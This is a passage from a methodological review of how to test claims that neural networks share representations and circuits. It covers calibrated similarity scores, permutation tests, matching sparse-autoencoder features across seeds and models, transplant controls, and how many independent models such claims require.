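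The same inflation affects comparisons between whole layers, which underlie the best-known claim of convergence between models. In the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a common statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. Their evidence was that more capable language models had layers more similar to those of vision models.

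*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways larger models can look more similar without having more in common.

One is width, the number of dimensions in a layer's activity. A popular measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how similar each pair of inputs is in one model with how similar the same pair is in the other. It should be near zero for unrelated models, but the project page for *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* gives its average for independent random activity as

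d / (d + n − 1),

where d is the width and n is the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.50 for a width of 1,024 and 0.80 for a width of 4,096. Real activity is less evenly spread over its dimensions, so its baseline is probably lower, but it still rises with width.

Searching across layers can also inflate the match between two models. Nobody knows in advance which layers should correspond, so researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons, and two 48-layer models give 2,304. Even if the models are unrelated, the expected highest score can grow with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

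A measure based on neighbours largely avoids the width problem. For each input, find the k inputs whose activity is closest to it in each model, and calculate what fraction of the two lists is the same. The average overlap for unrelated models is

k / (n − 1),

which does not depend on width. With k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, it is about 0.01. The search over layers can still inflate it.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues apply a permutation test to the number that the researcher will actually report:

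1. Run both models on the same n inputs and record the activity in every layer.
2. Score every pair of layers and take the maximum. Call it T.
3. Shuffle the inputs of the second model, so that its activity on a picture of a dog might now be paired with the first model's activity on the caption of a landscape. Use the same shuffle for all its layers.
4. Score every pair of layers again and take the new maximum.
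5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 K times and calculate

p = (1 + number of shuffled maxima at least as large as T) / (K + 1).

Shuffling breaks only the link between the models, preserving each model's activity, its width and the similarities between its own layers. If each layer were shuffled separately, the activity of neighbouring layers would no longer be correlated. The search would then cover more independent comparisons than the real search, which would usually make the shuffled maxima too high.

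Researchers are most likely to skip step 4. If they test each pair of layers separately and report the best pair that passes, the result may be due to chance, because some of the hundreds of pairs will pass by chance, as in a long list of motif tests. Gröger and colleagues confirmed in simulations that scores calibrated pair by pair still rise with depth, whereas calibrating the maximum score removes the trend.

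They also convert the result into a calibrated score. If τ is the value that the maximum exceeds only 5 per cent of the time under shuffling, and 1 is the highest possible score, then

calibrated score = (T − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if T is below τ.

In an invented example, two small models have a similarity score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50, and two large models have a score of 0.70 with a threshold of 0.68. The large models look more similar before calibration, but their calibrated score is only 0.06, compared with 0.20 for the small models.

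Gröger and colleagues applied the method to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching text, as Huh and colleagues had. For each measure, they calculated how strongly similarity rose with the language model's capability:

| Measure | Correlation with capability before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes (how well a rotation lays one model's activity over the other's) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
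| Neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close to one another but not on overall geometry, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Most of the trend in overall geometry came from the size of the models, but a correlation of 0.45 is not zero. According to the project page, a small genuine signal remains in CKA after calibration, and calibration can't correct a poor choice of inputs or models.

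### A relationship is weaker than a shared mechanism

The null hypothesis of this permutation test is only that the two models' activity is unrelated, so anything that links their responses to the same input can lead to a rejection. An image model and a language model that both separate dogs from landscapes will pass, even if they separate them in very different ways. The detectors of fur and of dog bodies that worried Olah and colleagues in 2020 will also pass, because they fire on many of the same pictures. Passing is necessary for a claim that two models share a circuit, but far from sufficient.

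The agreement on neighbours may also be coarser than it seems. *Representational Convergence is not One Thing*, an essay on this debate, describes work by Koepke and colleagues (2026) that repeated the comparison with far more inputs. When only the single nearest neighbour counted, agreement between vision and language models fell from about 0.135 among 1,024 inputs to about 0.001 among 15 million. The smaller set may contain only one other guitar to match a picture of a guitar, so that guitar will be the nearest neighbour in any two reasonably good models. When there are millions of inputs, many are good candidates, and the nearest one differs between models.

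Both figures are well above chance. By the k/(n − 1) formula, 0.135 is about 140 times the chance level for 1,024 inputs, while 0.001 is about 15,000 times the chance level for 15 million. The evidence for a relationship is, if anything, stronger with 15 million inputs, but the models agree on the nearest neighbour only once in a thousand cases. A p-value alone would not show this drop in agreement, so researchers should also report the amount of agreement and the number of inputs.

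A more restrictive shuffle can bring the test closer to detecting a shared mechanism. If the researcher shuffles only among pictures of dogs, both models' responses stay linked to the presence of a dog. A fur detector and a dog-body detector should then agree little more than they do in the shuffled baseline, while two fur detectors should still agree more than that, because visible fur varies from dog to dog. For language models, the researcher could shuffle among occurrences of the same token, so that a match has to reflect the context, not just the token.

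Restricted shuffles are also necessary when inputs come in groups. Gröger and colleagues note that their guarantees assume exchangeable inputs, meaning that any pairing would be equally likely if the models were unrelated. Tokens within a document are not exchangeable. Shuffling them individually destroys the similarity between neighbouring tokens and makes the null distribution too narrow, while shuffling whole documents of equal length preserves that similarity.

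### Matching learned features across models

Because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, many researchers match sparse-autoencoder features instead. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on different models, mostly from the same family. They paired each feature with the most correlated feature in the other model. They discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, pairs whose top tokens had no word in common, and cases where several features shared a partner. About 20 per cent of the pairs typically remained.

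For those pairs, they tested whether the features' directions had the same arrangement in both models. One measure, SVCCA, scores how well linear transformations can align the two sets of directions. The score was 0.70 between a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, and it averaged 0.009 when they paired the same features at random.

Such a large gap is good evidence that the matching found real structure. The search matched features by their activity, while SVCCA compared their directions, so the search did not directly maximise the final score. But the null model shuffles pairs that have already been through the search and the filters, without repeating either. Lan and colleagues also report that the filter for punctuation and similar tokens raised the scores significantly. A stricter null would shuffle the input texts for one model and rerun the whole procedure, including the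 filters. The 0.70 score applies only to the fifth or so of features that survived.

Small groups of features also need their own baselines. Lan and colleagues compared features in two Pythia models. The 24 emotion features scored 0.83, against 0.15 for random pairing, and the 228 time features scored 0.59, against 0.05. In two Gemma models, 21 country features scored 0.39 against a baseline of 0.17, but the difference was not significant.

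### Features that disagree between seeds

An autoencoder is itself a trained network, so its features depend on its own seed as well as on the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) measured this dependence by training pairs of autoencoders on the same language model and data, changing only the autoencoder's seed. Paulo and Belrose matched features with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights (which determine when it is active) and matching by decoder weights (which determine the direction it adds) gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each.

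Autoencoders trained with different seeds shared only 42 per cent of their features on Pythia-160M, and 30 per cent on Llama 3 8B, where the dictionary was larger. Even with nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of one autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others. Many of these unmatched features had clear interpretations.

The threshold of 0.7 is well above what a search would find among random directions, so the shared features are real matches. For 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions, the formula for the best match, with the number of dimensions in place of the number of inputs, gives a similarity of about √(2 ln 32,768 / 768) ≈ 0.16. It is surprising how many features have no match. As with repeated circuit searches, agreement within a model limits how much agreement to expect between models, so an overlap of 40 per cent between two models would not suggest that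 they differ.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the most substantial reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated, for each feature, the probability that a similar one appears in another run. Most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable features responded more often to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. Removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to allow for their lower activity, still did much less damage to the autoencoder's reconstructions and the model's predictions.

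Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different runs occupy much the same region of activity space, even though the individual directions differ. On this account, the autoencoders find the same region but divide it up differently. This is plausible, but the region's effective dimension is about 60 per cent of that of the whole space, and a random direction would have about 60 per cent of its squared length inside a subspace of that size. Overlap between runs is therefore evidence of a shared region only to the extent that it exceeds 60 per cent.

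Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, added two controls. When they rotated one autoencoder's directions at random, keeping the angles between them, no feature had a match above 0.7. They also checked whether matched features fire on the same tokens. The median correlation was 0.90 for the best match and at most 0.03 for the second-best match. The second-best match is a demanding comparison because it comes from the same search over the same candidates. If its correlation had been nearly as high, the directions would have been too crowded for the best match to be strong evidence of a shared feature.

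Agreement between seeds varies widely with dictionary size. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained dictionaries of only 15 features to classify the steps in a model's reasoning.

| Study | Features in the dictionary | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% shared |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% shared |
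| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 | 16,384 | 75% average chance of reappearing |
| Lim and colleagues, Pythia-70M | 8,192 | 64% found in both other runs |
| *Base Models Know How to Reason* | 15 | 93% matched |

These studies differ in their models, matching rules and training, so size explains only part of the spread. But Paulo and Belrose also found that larger dictionaries agree less when the model stays the same. Other settings can matter even more. Lim and colleagues' 64 per cent came from autoencoders that allowed 64 active features per token, and the figure fell to 3 per cent with 256.

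Some agreement between seeds comes from what the runs share besides the model. Archetypal autoencoders, which build each feature out of typical data points, had seemed far more consistent than ordinary ones. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) traced this to every run starting from the same dictionary, so the distance between two runs was zero before training and stayed at zero. When the runs started from different dictionaries, the archetypal runs ended about 0.35 apart, compared with 0.17 for ordinary autoencoders. Brzozowski and Chung recommend plotting the distance between runs throughout training, since only runs that start apart can show convergence.

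They also found that cosine similarity is misleading if the activity has a large mean. The centres of clusters in Pythia-160M's activity had an average cosine similarity of 0.36 with one another, which fell to 0.002 after they subtracted the mean.

Other shared training settings are also easy to overlook. The developers of Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection of autoencoders, told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in it started from the same seed. All runs in Paulo and Belrose's own study, and all runs in Lim and colleagues' study, used the data in the same order, which Lim and colleagues think makes features easier to match. A study of matching across models should therefore use different autoencoder seeds and data orders for each model.

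### Dictionaries trained on both models at once

Instead of matching features afterwards, researchers can train one dictionary on several models together. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread described an early version, the crosscoder, in 2024. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025), a single autoencoder takes in the activity of any one of several vision models and reconstructs the activity of all of them. For two models with activity a and b, training reduces

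|a − D₁z|² + |b − D₂z|²,

where z is a common list of feature activities, and D₁ and D₂ translate it into each model's own activity. Every feature has a direction in both models from the start, so there is nothing left to match.

Training favours features that serve both models. If one model recognises rabbits by their ears and another by their fur, a single feature active on pictures of rabbits can write the ear signal into the first model and the fur signal into the second. This reduces the error for both models with one active feature, whereas separate features for ears and fur would require two. The researcher would then find a universal rabbit feature, even though the models recognise rabbits differently.

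Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, extended the approach from features to circuits. They built "universal circuits" from cross-layer transcoders, which are auxiliary networks whose features take a model's activity at one layer as input and help predict the output of later layers. The team trained one transcoder on each pair of large vision models, then pruned it separately for each model to get the circuit for a class such as "rabbit". The features that remained in both circuits after pruning, typically a few hundred, achieved 89 to 98 per cent of the full circuit's classification accuracy in both models. Hundreds of other features remained in only one of the two circuits.

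The second group shows that joint training did not make the circuits identical. But all the features come from a dictionary that both models had to use, so we can't tell how many of the shared features would exist without that constraint. Transcoder features can also write directly to distant layers, which lets the transcoder replace a chain of steps with a shortcut. If two models reach the same conclusion through different intermediate steps, their shortcuts may look the same.

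Several controls would help to separate sharing that was already in the models from sharing that the training imposed:

| Control | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|
| Replace one model with an untrained copy | The circuits share nearly as many features |
| During training, pair each image with a different image of the same class | The shared features hardly change, so they may track only the class |
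| Use two models known to work differently | The method reports as much sharing as before |
| Compare one model's rabbit circuit with the other's car circuit | The overlap is about as large as for the same class |
| Retrain the joint dictionary from new seeds | Different features come out as shared |
| Train a separate dictionary for each model and match the features afterwards | Few shared features have a counterpart |

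Models known to work differently are the most informative of these controls, because they show whether the method can return a negative result. Sun and Toneva's hand-built networks, some of which sort a list while others look for duplicates, would be good candidates. The last control is weaker, since separate dictionaries differ even for the same model. The researcher would have to compare the number of counterparts with the number found between two dictionaries for one model.

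With more than two models, requiring a component to appear in every one can make a shared circuit look much smaller than it is. If a search independently finds a truly shared component 80 per cent of the time in each model, it will find that component in all of five models only 0.8⁵ ≈ 33 per cent of the time. Bayat Makou and colleagues saw a similar effect within single models when they looked for edges common to all five of their word-frequency conditions. Those edges alone retained 71 per cent of performance in the smallest Pythia model and 14 per cent in the largest. Edges found in at least three conditions closed the gap.

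### Transplanting matched components

Lim and colleagues note that features that fire on the same tokens may still have different causal roles, and that only interventions can show whether they do. The same applies to attention heads. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that in language models with about a billion parameters, a head can have the expected attention pattern even if the task doesn't depend on it.

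A transplant tests the causal role directly. The researcher finds matching components on one set of inputs, then turns to new inputs, removes the component from the second model and inserts the translated activity of its partner in the first. The result is

recovery = (score with transplant − score with component removed) / (intact score − score with component removed).

Suppose the intact model scores 4.0 and removing the component reduces this to 1.0. If a transplant from the matched component brings the score back to 3.4, the recovery is 80 per cent. To test whether the match matters, the researcher also has to transplant the second-best match and some unmatched components that are about equally active. If those recover only 10 per cent, the match matters, but if they recover 75 per cent, almost any reasonable activity would have worked about as well. Another useful control is to transplant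 the matched component's activity on the wrong input, which should push the model towards the wrong answer and not merely fail to help.

Some translation between the models is unavoidable. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, an independent researcher found that autoencoder features can appear to match across models by the usual measure even when one model's autoencoder reconstructs another model's activity poorly. The reconstruction score was negative, which normally means that the autoencoder did worse than guessing the average. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* reports that a single rotation, fitted to one batch of activity, can carry both autoencoder features and steering vectors (directions that change a model's behaviour when added to its activity) between separately trained models as large as Pythia-70M.

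A rotation is a good way to translate one model's activations into another's because it preserves lengths and angles, so it can't build a feature that the first model lacks. A more flexible translator might compute the feature itself. But even a rotation in 512 dimensions has about 131,000 adjustable numbers, so the researcher should fit it on one set of inputs and test it on another. Fitting a second rotation to shuffled inputs would show how close a match fitting alone can produce.

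Methods that translate whole circuits between models need similar care. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) multiplies one model's component importance scores by a learned matrix to predict which components matter in another model, then tests the predicted circuit's faithfulness there. Since the components that matter for one task often matter for others, the matrix could succeed by always predicting the same ones. The control is to give the matrix the first model's scores for an unrelated task. If the predicted circuit is still about as faithful on the original task, the first model's circuit for that task contributed little to the prediction.

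In the most ambitious transplant so far, Thasarathan and colleagues used their universal circuits to transfer a class from one vision model to another without any gradient steps in the second model. This result is much harder to explain away than a high correlation, because the transplanted parts had to work in the second model. It would be most convincing for a class left out of the joint dictionary's training data, since the dictionary could otherwise have already learned the translation for that class.

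A perfect transplant may show only that two models represent information in compatible forms. In the quotation-mark circuit, a signal that means "double quote" would work in another model regardless of how the first model computed it. To test the circuit, the researcher also has to transplant the earlier steps and check that each one changes the later steps as it does in the original model. If only the final signal transfers, the models share a representation of the answer but not the circuit that computes it.

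## Sampling models: how many, and how independent

A successful transplant shows that two particular models share at least part of a circuit. How well this evidence generalizes to other models depends on how many models the researcher sampled and how closely related those models are.

### More prompts do not add models

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes an artifact, meaning one trained model, from the procedure that produced it, which includes the architecture, the training data and how the weights are initialized. Researchers can learn more about the artifact by testing a circuit on more prompts, but they need more models to learn about the procedure.

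Suppose a researcher wants to know how much of a task a circuit explains, averaged over all the models that a procedure might produce. In this invented example, the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, and the prompts vary in difficulty with a standard deviation of 0.30. If we ignore any interaction between the two, the standard error of the average is

√(0.10² / models + 0.30² / prompts).

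With five models and 100 prompts, the standard error is 0.054. Increasing the number of prompts to 10,000 lowers it only to 0.045, about the minimum for five models. Using 20 models with the original 100 prompts lowers it to 0.037 and takes one twenty-fifth as many evaluations as five models with 10,000 prompts.

### What ten out of ten proves

Let p be the circuit's prevalence, which is the share of models in the population that have it. If the researcher draws n models independently, the chance that all of them have the circuit is pⁿ. A perfect record is therefore unlikely when p is low, and the 95 per cent confidence bound is the prevalence at which a perfect record has a probability of exactly 5 per cent:

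p = 0.05^(1/n).

| Record | Prevalence is at least |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% |
| 3 of 3 | 37% |
| 5 of 5 | 55% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 25 of 25 | 89% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |
| 299 of 299 | 99% |

Finding a circuit in five out of five models is still compatible with almost half of all models lacking it. A single failure considerably weakens the lower bound on prevalence. Finding the circuit in nine out of ten models establishes a prevalence of only at least 61 per cent, and a researcher with one failure needs 93 models to establish at least 95 per cent.

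Researchers should not count the model in which they discovered a circuit towards n, because they defined the circuit by looking at that model, so it was bound to fit.

The bound also assumes that the search makes no mistakes. If the search wrongly detects the circuit in 20 per cent of the models that lack it, finding the circuit in ten out of ten models establishes a prevalence of only (0.74 − 0.20) / 0.80 ≈ 68 per cent. An unreliable search can also miss circuits, so it will rarely find even a universal circuit in all of 59 models. Researchers can reasonably repeat the search after a failure, but only if they give the successes the same scrutiny.

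### Forty species that count as three

Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy, and biologists had the same difficulty when comparing species. Someone might measure brain size and body size in many species and test whether the two are correlated, counting each species as a data point. Felsenstein (1985), in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, objected that species inherit much of their form from common ancestors. If eight species are four pairs of close relatives, they provide little more than four independent points.

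In a worse example, Felsenstein simulated 40 species that fell into two groups of 20 close relatives. An ordinary test found a significant relationship between two traits, although neither group showed one on its own. The relationship came from the difference between the two groups' averages, and a straight line passes through any two points. Felsenstein calculated that the number of independent points was "more nearly 3 than 40".

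Random sampling does not make related models independent. If two species each give rise to 100 nearly identical daughter species, 50 species drawn at random from the 200 are still, in effect, a sample of two. A random sample of 50 language models from a public repository would have a similar problem, because most new models inherit training data or initial weights from existing ones (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024, *PhyloLM*).

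The same mistake can make two circuits seem to depend on each other. Hair and mammary glands each evolved only once in mammals, so their joint presence in thousands of species is no evidence that they evolved together. But *Evolutionary Sample Size and Consilience in Phylogenetic Comparative Analysis* reports that a commonly used statistical model supports the conclusion that they did. If every fine-tuned descendant of one language model has the same two circuits, researchers have likewise seen the combination arise only once.

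Felsenstein allowed one exception, for traits that respond almost instantly to the current environment. Ancestry leaves no trace in such traits, so each species can count separately. The equivalent in neural networks would be a circuit that training always builds to suit the task, whatever the network's origins. Someone who believes in universality may expect this, but they can't assume it when they count their models, because the sample is supposed to test it.

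### The design effect

Survey statisticians have a simple way to discount related observations:

effective number of models = n / (1 + (m − 1)r),

where n is the number of models, m is the number in each family, and r is the correlation between models in the same family. The denominator is called the design effect. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* applies it to students who attend the same seminar group.

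If r is 0, one model's result says nothing about its relatives, and if r is 1, the whole family always agrees. For a circuit that half of all models have, an r of 0.8 means that two models from the same family agree 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for two from different families. The arrangement of a sample of 12 models then matters a great deal:

| Arrangement of 12 models | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 | r = 1 |
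|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 families of 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 6 families of 2 | 10 | 8 | 6.7 | 6 |
| 3 families of 4 | 7.5 | 4.8 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 1 family of 12 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1 |

When the models are related, researchers can estimate roughly what a perfect record shows by putting the effective number of models into the prevalence bound. Ten models from two families of five, with an r of 0.8, have an effective number of 2.4, which lowers the bound from 74 per cent to 28 per cent. This is approximate because the design effect describes the variance of an average, not the chance of a perfect record.

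The right value of r also depends on the claim. Ten training runs that differ only in their seeds are ten independent draws for a claim about their shared recipe, but a single family for a claim about language models in general. A researcher therefore can't count the independent models without first specifying the population.

### Four Qwen models and two others

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, searched six models from three families for a circuit that compares numbers. They used prompts such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:", and each model chose correctly between "Yes" and "No" at least 98 per cent of the time.

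In Qwen2.5-3b, the first model studied, patching singled out two attention heads in layer 24. Principal component analysis was used to plot the model's activity along the two directions in which it varied most. Prompts with the answers "Yes" and "No" overlapped in the activity entering layer 24 but formed separate groups in the activity leaving it. Pushing the heads' output along its main direction often reversed the answer. The heads therefore seemed to create the answer signal, not just pass it on. Three more Qwen models had one or two similar heads, all between 60 and 67 per cent of the way through the layers.

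In Llama 3 8B, the two groups were already separate in the activity entering layer 13, although the head with the largest effect was in layer 15. In Gemma 2 9B, they began to separate around layer 18, well before the head with the largest effect in layer 25. Bhardia and colleagues concluded that these heads amplify an existing signal and that the Qwen structure does not generalise to the Llama and Gemma families.

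Four models out of six have the structure, which is a majority, but they amount to one family out of three. Because the families are of unequal size, the simple design effect is too lenient here. *The ThRombolysis in UnconTrolled Hypertension (TRUTH) protocol*, a plan for a stroke study, uses a version by Kerry and Bland that allows for this:

design effect = 1 + r((cv² + 1)m − 1),

where m is now the average family size and cv is the standard deviation of the family sizes divided by their average. Families of 4, 1 and 1 have an average of 2 and a cv² of 0.5, so the design effect is 1 + 2r. If the Qwen models always agree, r is 1 and the six models count as two. That is fewer than the number of families because Qwen dominates an average that gives every model equal weight. Giving each family equal weight brings the effective number back to three. Even then, one success in three gives a 95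 per cent confidence interval for the share of families that runs from about 1 to 91 per cent.

The study includes one model from each of the other families, so it can't show why they differ. Llama 3 and Gemma 2 are the two largest models in the sample and the only two that the paper lists as instruction-tuned, so the difference could come from the family, the size or the tuning. Either model could also be unusual within its family. Testing a small base model from each family would help separate these explanations.

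The two negative results are not equally convincing either. Bhardia and colleagues also argue that no small set of heads stands out in Llama 3 or Gemma 2, but their own scores support this better for Gemma 2:

| Model | Largest effect of patching one head | Second largest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3b | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-4b | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-1.7b | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7b | 0.22 | 0.13 |
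| Llama 3 8B | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The leading head stands out more clearly in Llama 3 than in Qwen2.5-7b, so the case that Llama 3 lacks the structure depends mainly on the early separation of the two groups. But the directions in which activity varies most may not be the ones that carry the answer, so the Qwen models may also contain an earlier signal that a two-dimensional summary misses. A classifier trained on the full activity of each layer would be a better test for such a signal.

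Even within the Qwen family, the four models seem to share heads that write the answer, but perhaps not the circuit that feeds those heads. The strongest connection that path patching found between heads had an effect of 0.40 in Qwen3-1.7b and 0.15 in Qwen2.5-3b, but only 0.06 and 0.02 in the two larger Qwen models. Bhardia and colleagues did not trace connections in Llama 3 or Gemma 2 because they had no clear set of heads to start from, and they acknowledge that both models may have a circuit spread over many components.

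### Which variation supports which claim

A sample supports a claim only about the properties that vary within it:

| What varies | What a consistent result supports | What the models still share |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | This recipe usually produces the circuit | Data, architecture, size and training settings |
| Size | The circuit does not depend on size within the range tested | Data, basic design and training settings |
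| Training data | The circuit is not peculiar to one dataset | Architecture and training settings |
| Architecture | The circuit does not depend on one design | Data, and usually the research team |
| Developer | The circuit is common among available models | Much of the public web, and published methods |

Varying everything at once is efficient if the circuit appears in every model sampled, since one sample then supports a broad claim. If some models lack the circuit, the researcher can't tell which difference was responsible, as with Llama 3 and Gemma 2. Generalizing across sizes needs particular caution. Finding a circuit at 1 billion and 7 billion parameters is a good reason to expect it at 3 billion, but expecting it at 700 billion is an extrapolation that no confidence bound covers.

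### What suites of seeds offer

Few researchers can afford to train a language model many times, so they depend on a few public collections. The MultiBERTs are 25 versions of BERT-Base, an early language model with 12 layers, that differ in their initial weights and the order of their training data. Each took about four and a half days to train on 16 of Google's specialised chips. Finding a circuit in all 25 would suggest that at least 89 per cent of models trained this way have it.

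The random seed can greatly change a model's behaviour even when its performance hardly changes. Sellam and colleagues tested how BERT models trained from different seeds match pronouns to occupations. Accuracy stayed close to 63 per cent across seeds, but gender bias varied widely. They measured it as the correlation between the models' errors and real employment statistics, which ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. Someone who tested only one of these models could have reported either negligible or severe bias.

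For generative models, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine seeds to the existing run at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each of the 50 runs has 154 saved checkpoints. Trott's study of previous-token heads used these seeds. Each new seed changes both the initial weights and how documents are packed into batches, so either could cause a difference between runs.

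Training followed a similar course in nearly all the runs. The exceptions were two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters. Their training loss spiked suddenly, and their accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average on tasks that the models could do. A team that trained only one model of this size could have studied an atypical one without knowing it. Researchers who claim universality should therefore state whether the claim covers such runs, and should set the rule for excluding them before looking for the circuit.

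Runs with similar accuracy also differed in their individual answers. By the end of training, runs that differed only in their seeds typically agreed with the original run at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Resampling models and prompts together

Sellam and colleagues also developed the Multi-Bootstrap, which measures the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of both seeds and test items:

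1. Draw a bootstrap sample of the seeds (at random, with replacement).
2. Draw a bootstrap sample of the test items.
3. Average the score over the chosen seeds and items.
4. Repeat this about 1,000 times and use the spread of the averages as the uncertainty.

They used it to compare two ways of reducing gender bias with training text in which they had swapped male and female pronouns. One was to continue training an existing model on this text, and the other was to train a new model on it from the start. The second method had a lower average bias, 0.192 against 0.256, but the p-value depended on what they resampled:

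| What they resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.005 |
| Test items (60 occupations) only | 0.053 |
| Seeds and test items together | 0.132 |

A study that resampled only seeds would have reported a highly significant difference, but that result would apply only to the 60 occupations used. With other occupations, the difference might well have disappeared.

The method suits circuit studies, where the score might be how faithfully a circuit reproduces each model's behaviour on each prompt. If the models come in families, the researcher should resample whole families and average the scores of the models within each one. Sellam and colleagues recommend this approach for nested sources of variation, such as several fine-tuning runs per pre-trained model. Comparisons of two circuits in the same models should use the same draws for both, so that differences between models cancel out.

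The Multi-Bootstrap is no use when a circuit appears in every sampled model. If all ten models have the circuit, every resample will too, so the method puts the prevalence at exactly 100 per cent with no uncertainty. The exact lower bound of 74 per cent is the right figure to report. With only three or four models, the bootstrap is unreliable whatever the results, because the sample shows so little of the variation between models.

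### What the Pythia sizes could show

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) mainly varied model size in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They followed circuits for four simple tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The tasks included the drink sentences and the greater-than task with years.

The components for these tasks appeared at similar times in models of different sizes. Name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the end of a drink sentence, formed after 2 to 8 billion tokens but did not always last. In Pythia-160m, one head began doing this after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion, and other heads took over. Tigges and colleagues used patching to measure how much the task depended on each step of the algorithm. These measurements stayed fairly stable while the heads changed, and they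 were generally high in the larger models. This is good evidence that the algorithm recurs across Pythia sizes even though the individual heads do not.

The one difference between sizes was that the Pythia-160m circuit did not use duplicate-token heads, which detect that a name has already occurred. Since Tigges and colleagues had one training run at each size, they couldn't tell whether the small size or the particular seed was responsible. The nine additional 160-million-parameter runs in PolyPythias would make this easy to check. If none of their circuits uses duplicate-token heads, size is the more likely explanation.

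The study's many checkpoints do not add to the sample of models, because all the checkpoints of a run share their initial weights and most of their training history. They show how a circuit develops in one model. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that all their models come from one family with a common architecture and training setup. Their results support treating findings from a small Pythia model as a sensible guide to larger Pythia models on easy tasks, but provide no evidence about other developers' models.

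### Finding out which models are related

Choosing independent models requires knowing their histories, which developers often keep private. Yax and colleagues tried to reconstruct them with methods from population genetics. They treated the opening of a text as a gene and each possible continuation as a variant of that gene. Their method samples 32 short continuations of 128 openings from each model and calculates

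S = Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) / √(Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)²),

where P₁(a|g) is how often the first model continues opening g with a, and each sum runs over all openings and continuations. S is 1 if the models have identical habits and 0 if their continuations never match. An algorithm from genetics then turns the distances, −log S, into a tree.

Yax and colleagues checked the method on five models descended from Mistral 7B, whose relationships were public, and recovered the correct tree. When they used openings from computer code instead of mathematics, the branches were still right but the root was in the wrong place. Across 111 open and 45 closed models, the method mostly grouped models into their known families. It mixed together the OPT, Pythia and Falcon families, which they attribute partly to shared web data. The method has some trouble with ancestors that are still in use, because the tree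 puts every model at the tip of a branch. It also has some trouble with chat interfaces that add hidden text to the prompt.

Such a tree is useful for choosing a varied sample, but using it afterwards to discount the results is risky. A researcher who attributes all similarity in the models' text to shared ancestry will mistake independent convergence for relatedness and wrongly discount evidence of universality.

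Weights provide cleaner evidence that models are related. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) match the hidden units of two models by similarity and check whether matched units tend to have the same position in their layer. The order of units in a layer is arbitrary, so models with independent initial weights should show no such tendency. In 210 pairs drawn from 21 models, the tests correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One model in these pairs had been trained on another 750 billion tokens since it split from Llama 2.

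These tests detect only inherited weights. Zhu and colleagues deliberately count two models as independent even if they learned from the same data or one learned from the other's outputs. Passing them is therefore necessary but not sufficient for the kind of independence that universality requires.

Different developers' models are not fully independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent for random guessing. Agreement was higher between models that shared a company or architecture, but also between accurate models that shared neither. In a separate set of leaderboard results, a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87 per cent of the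 questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

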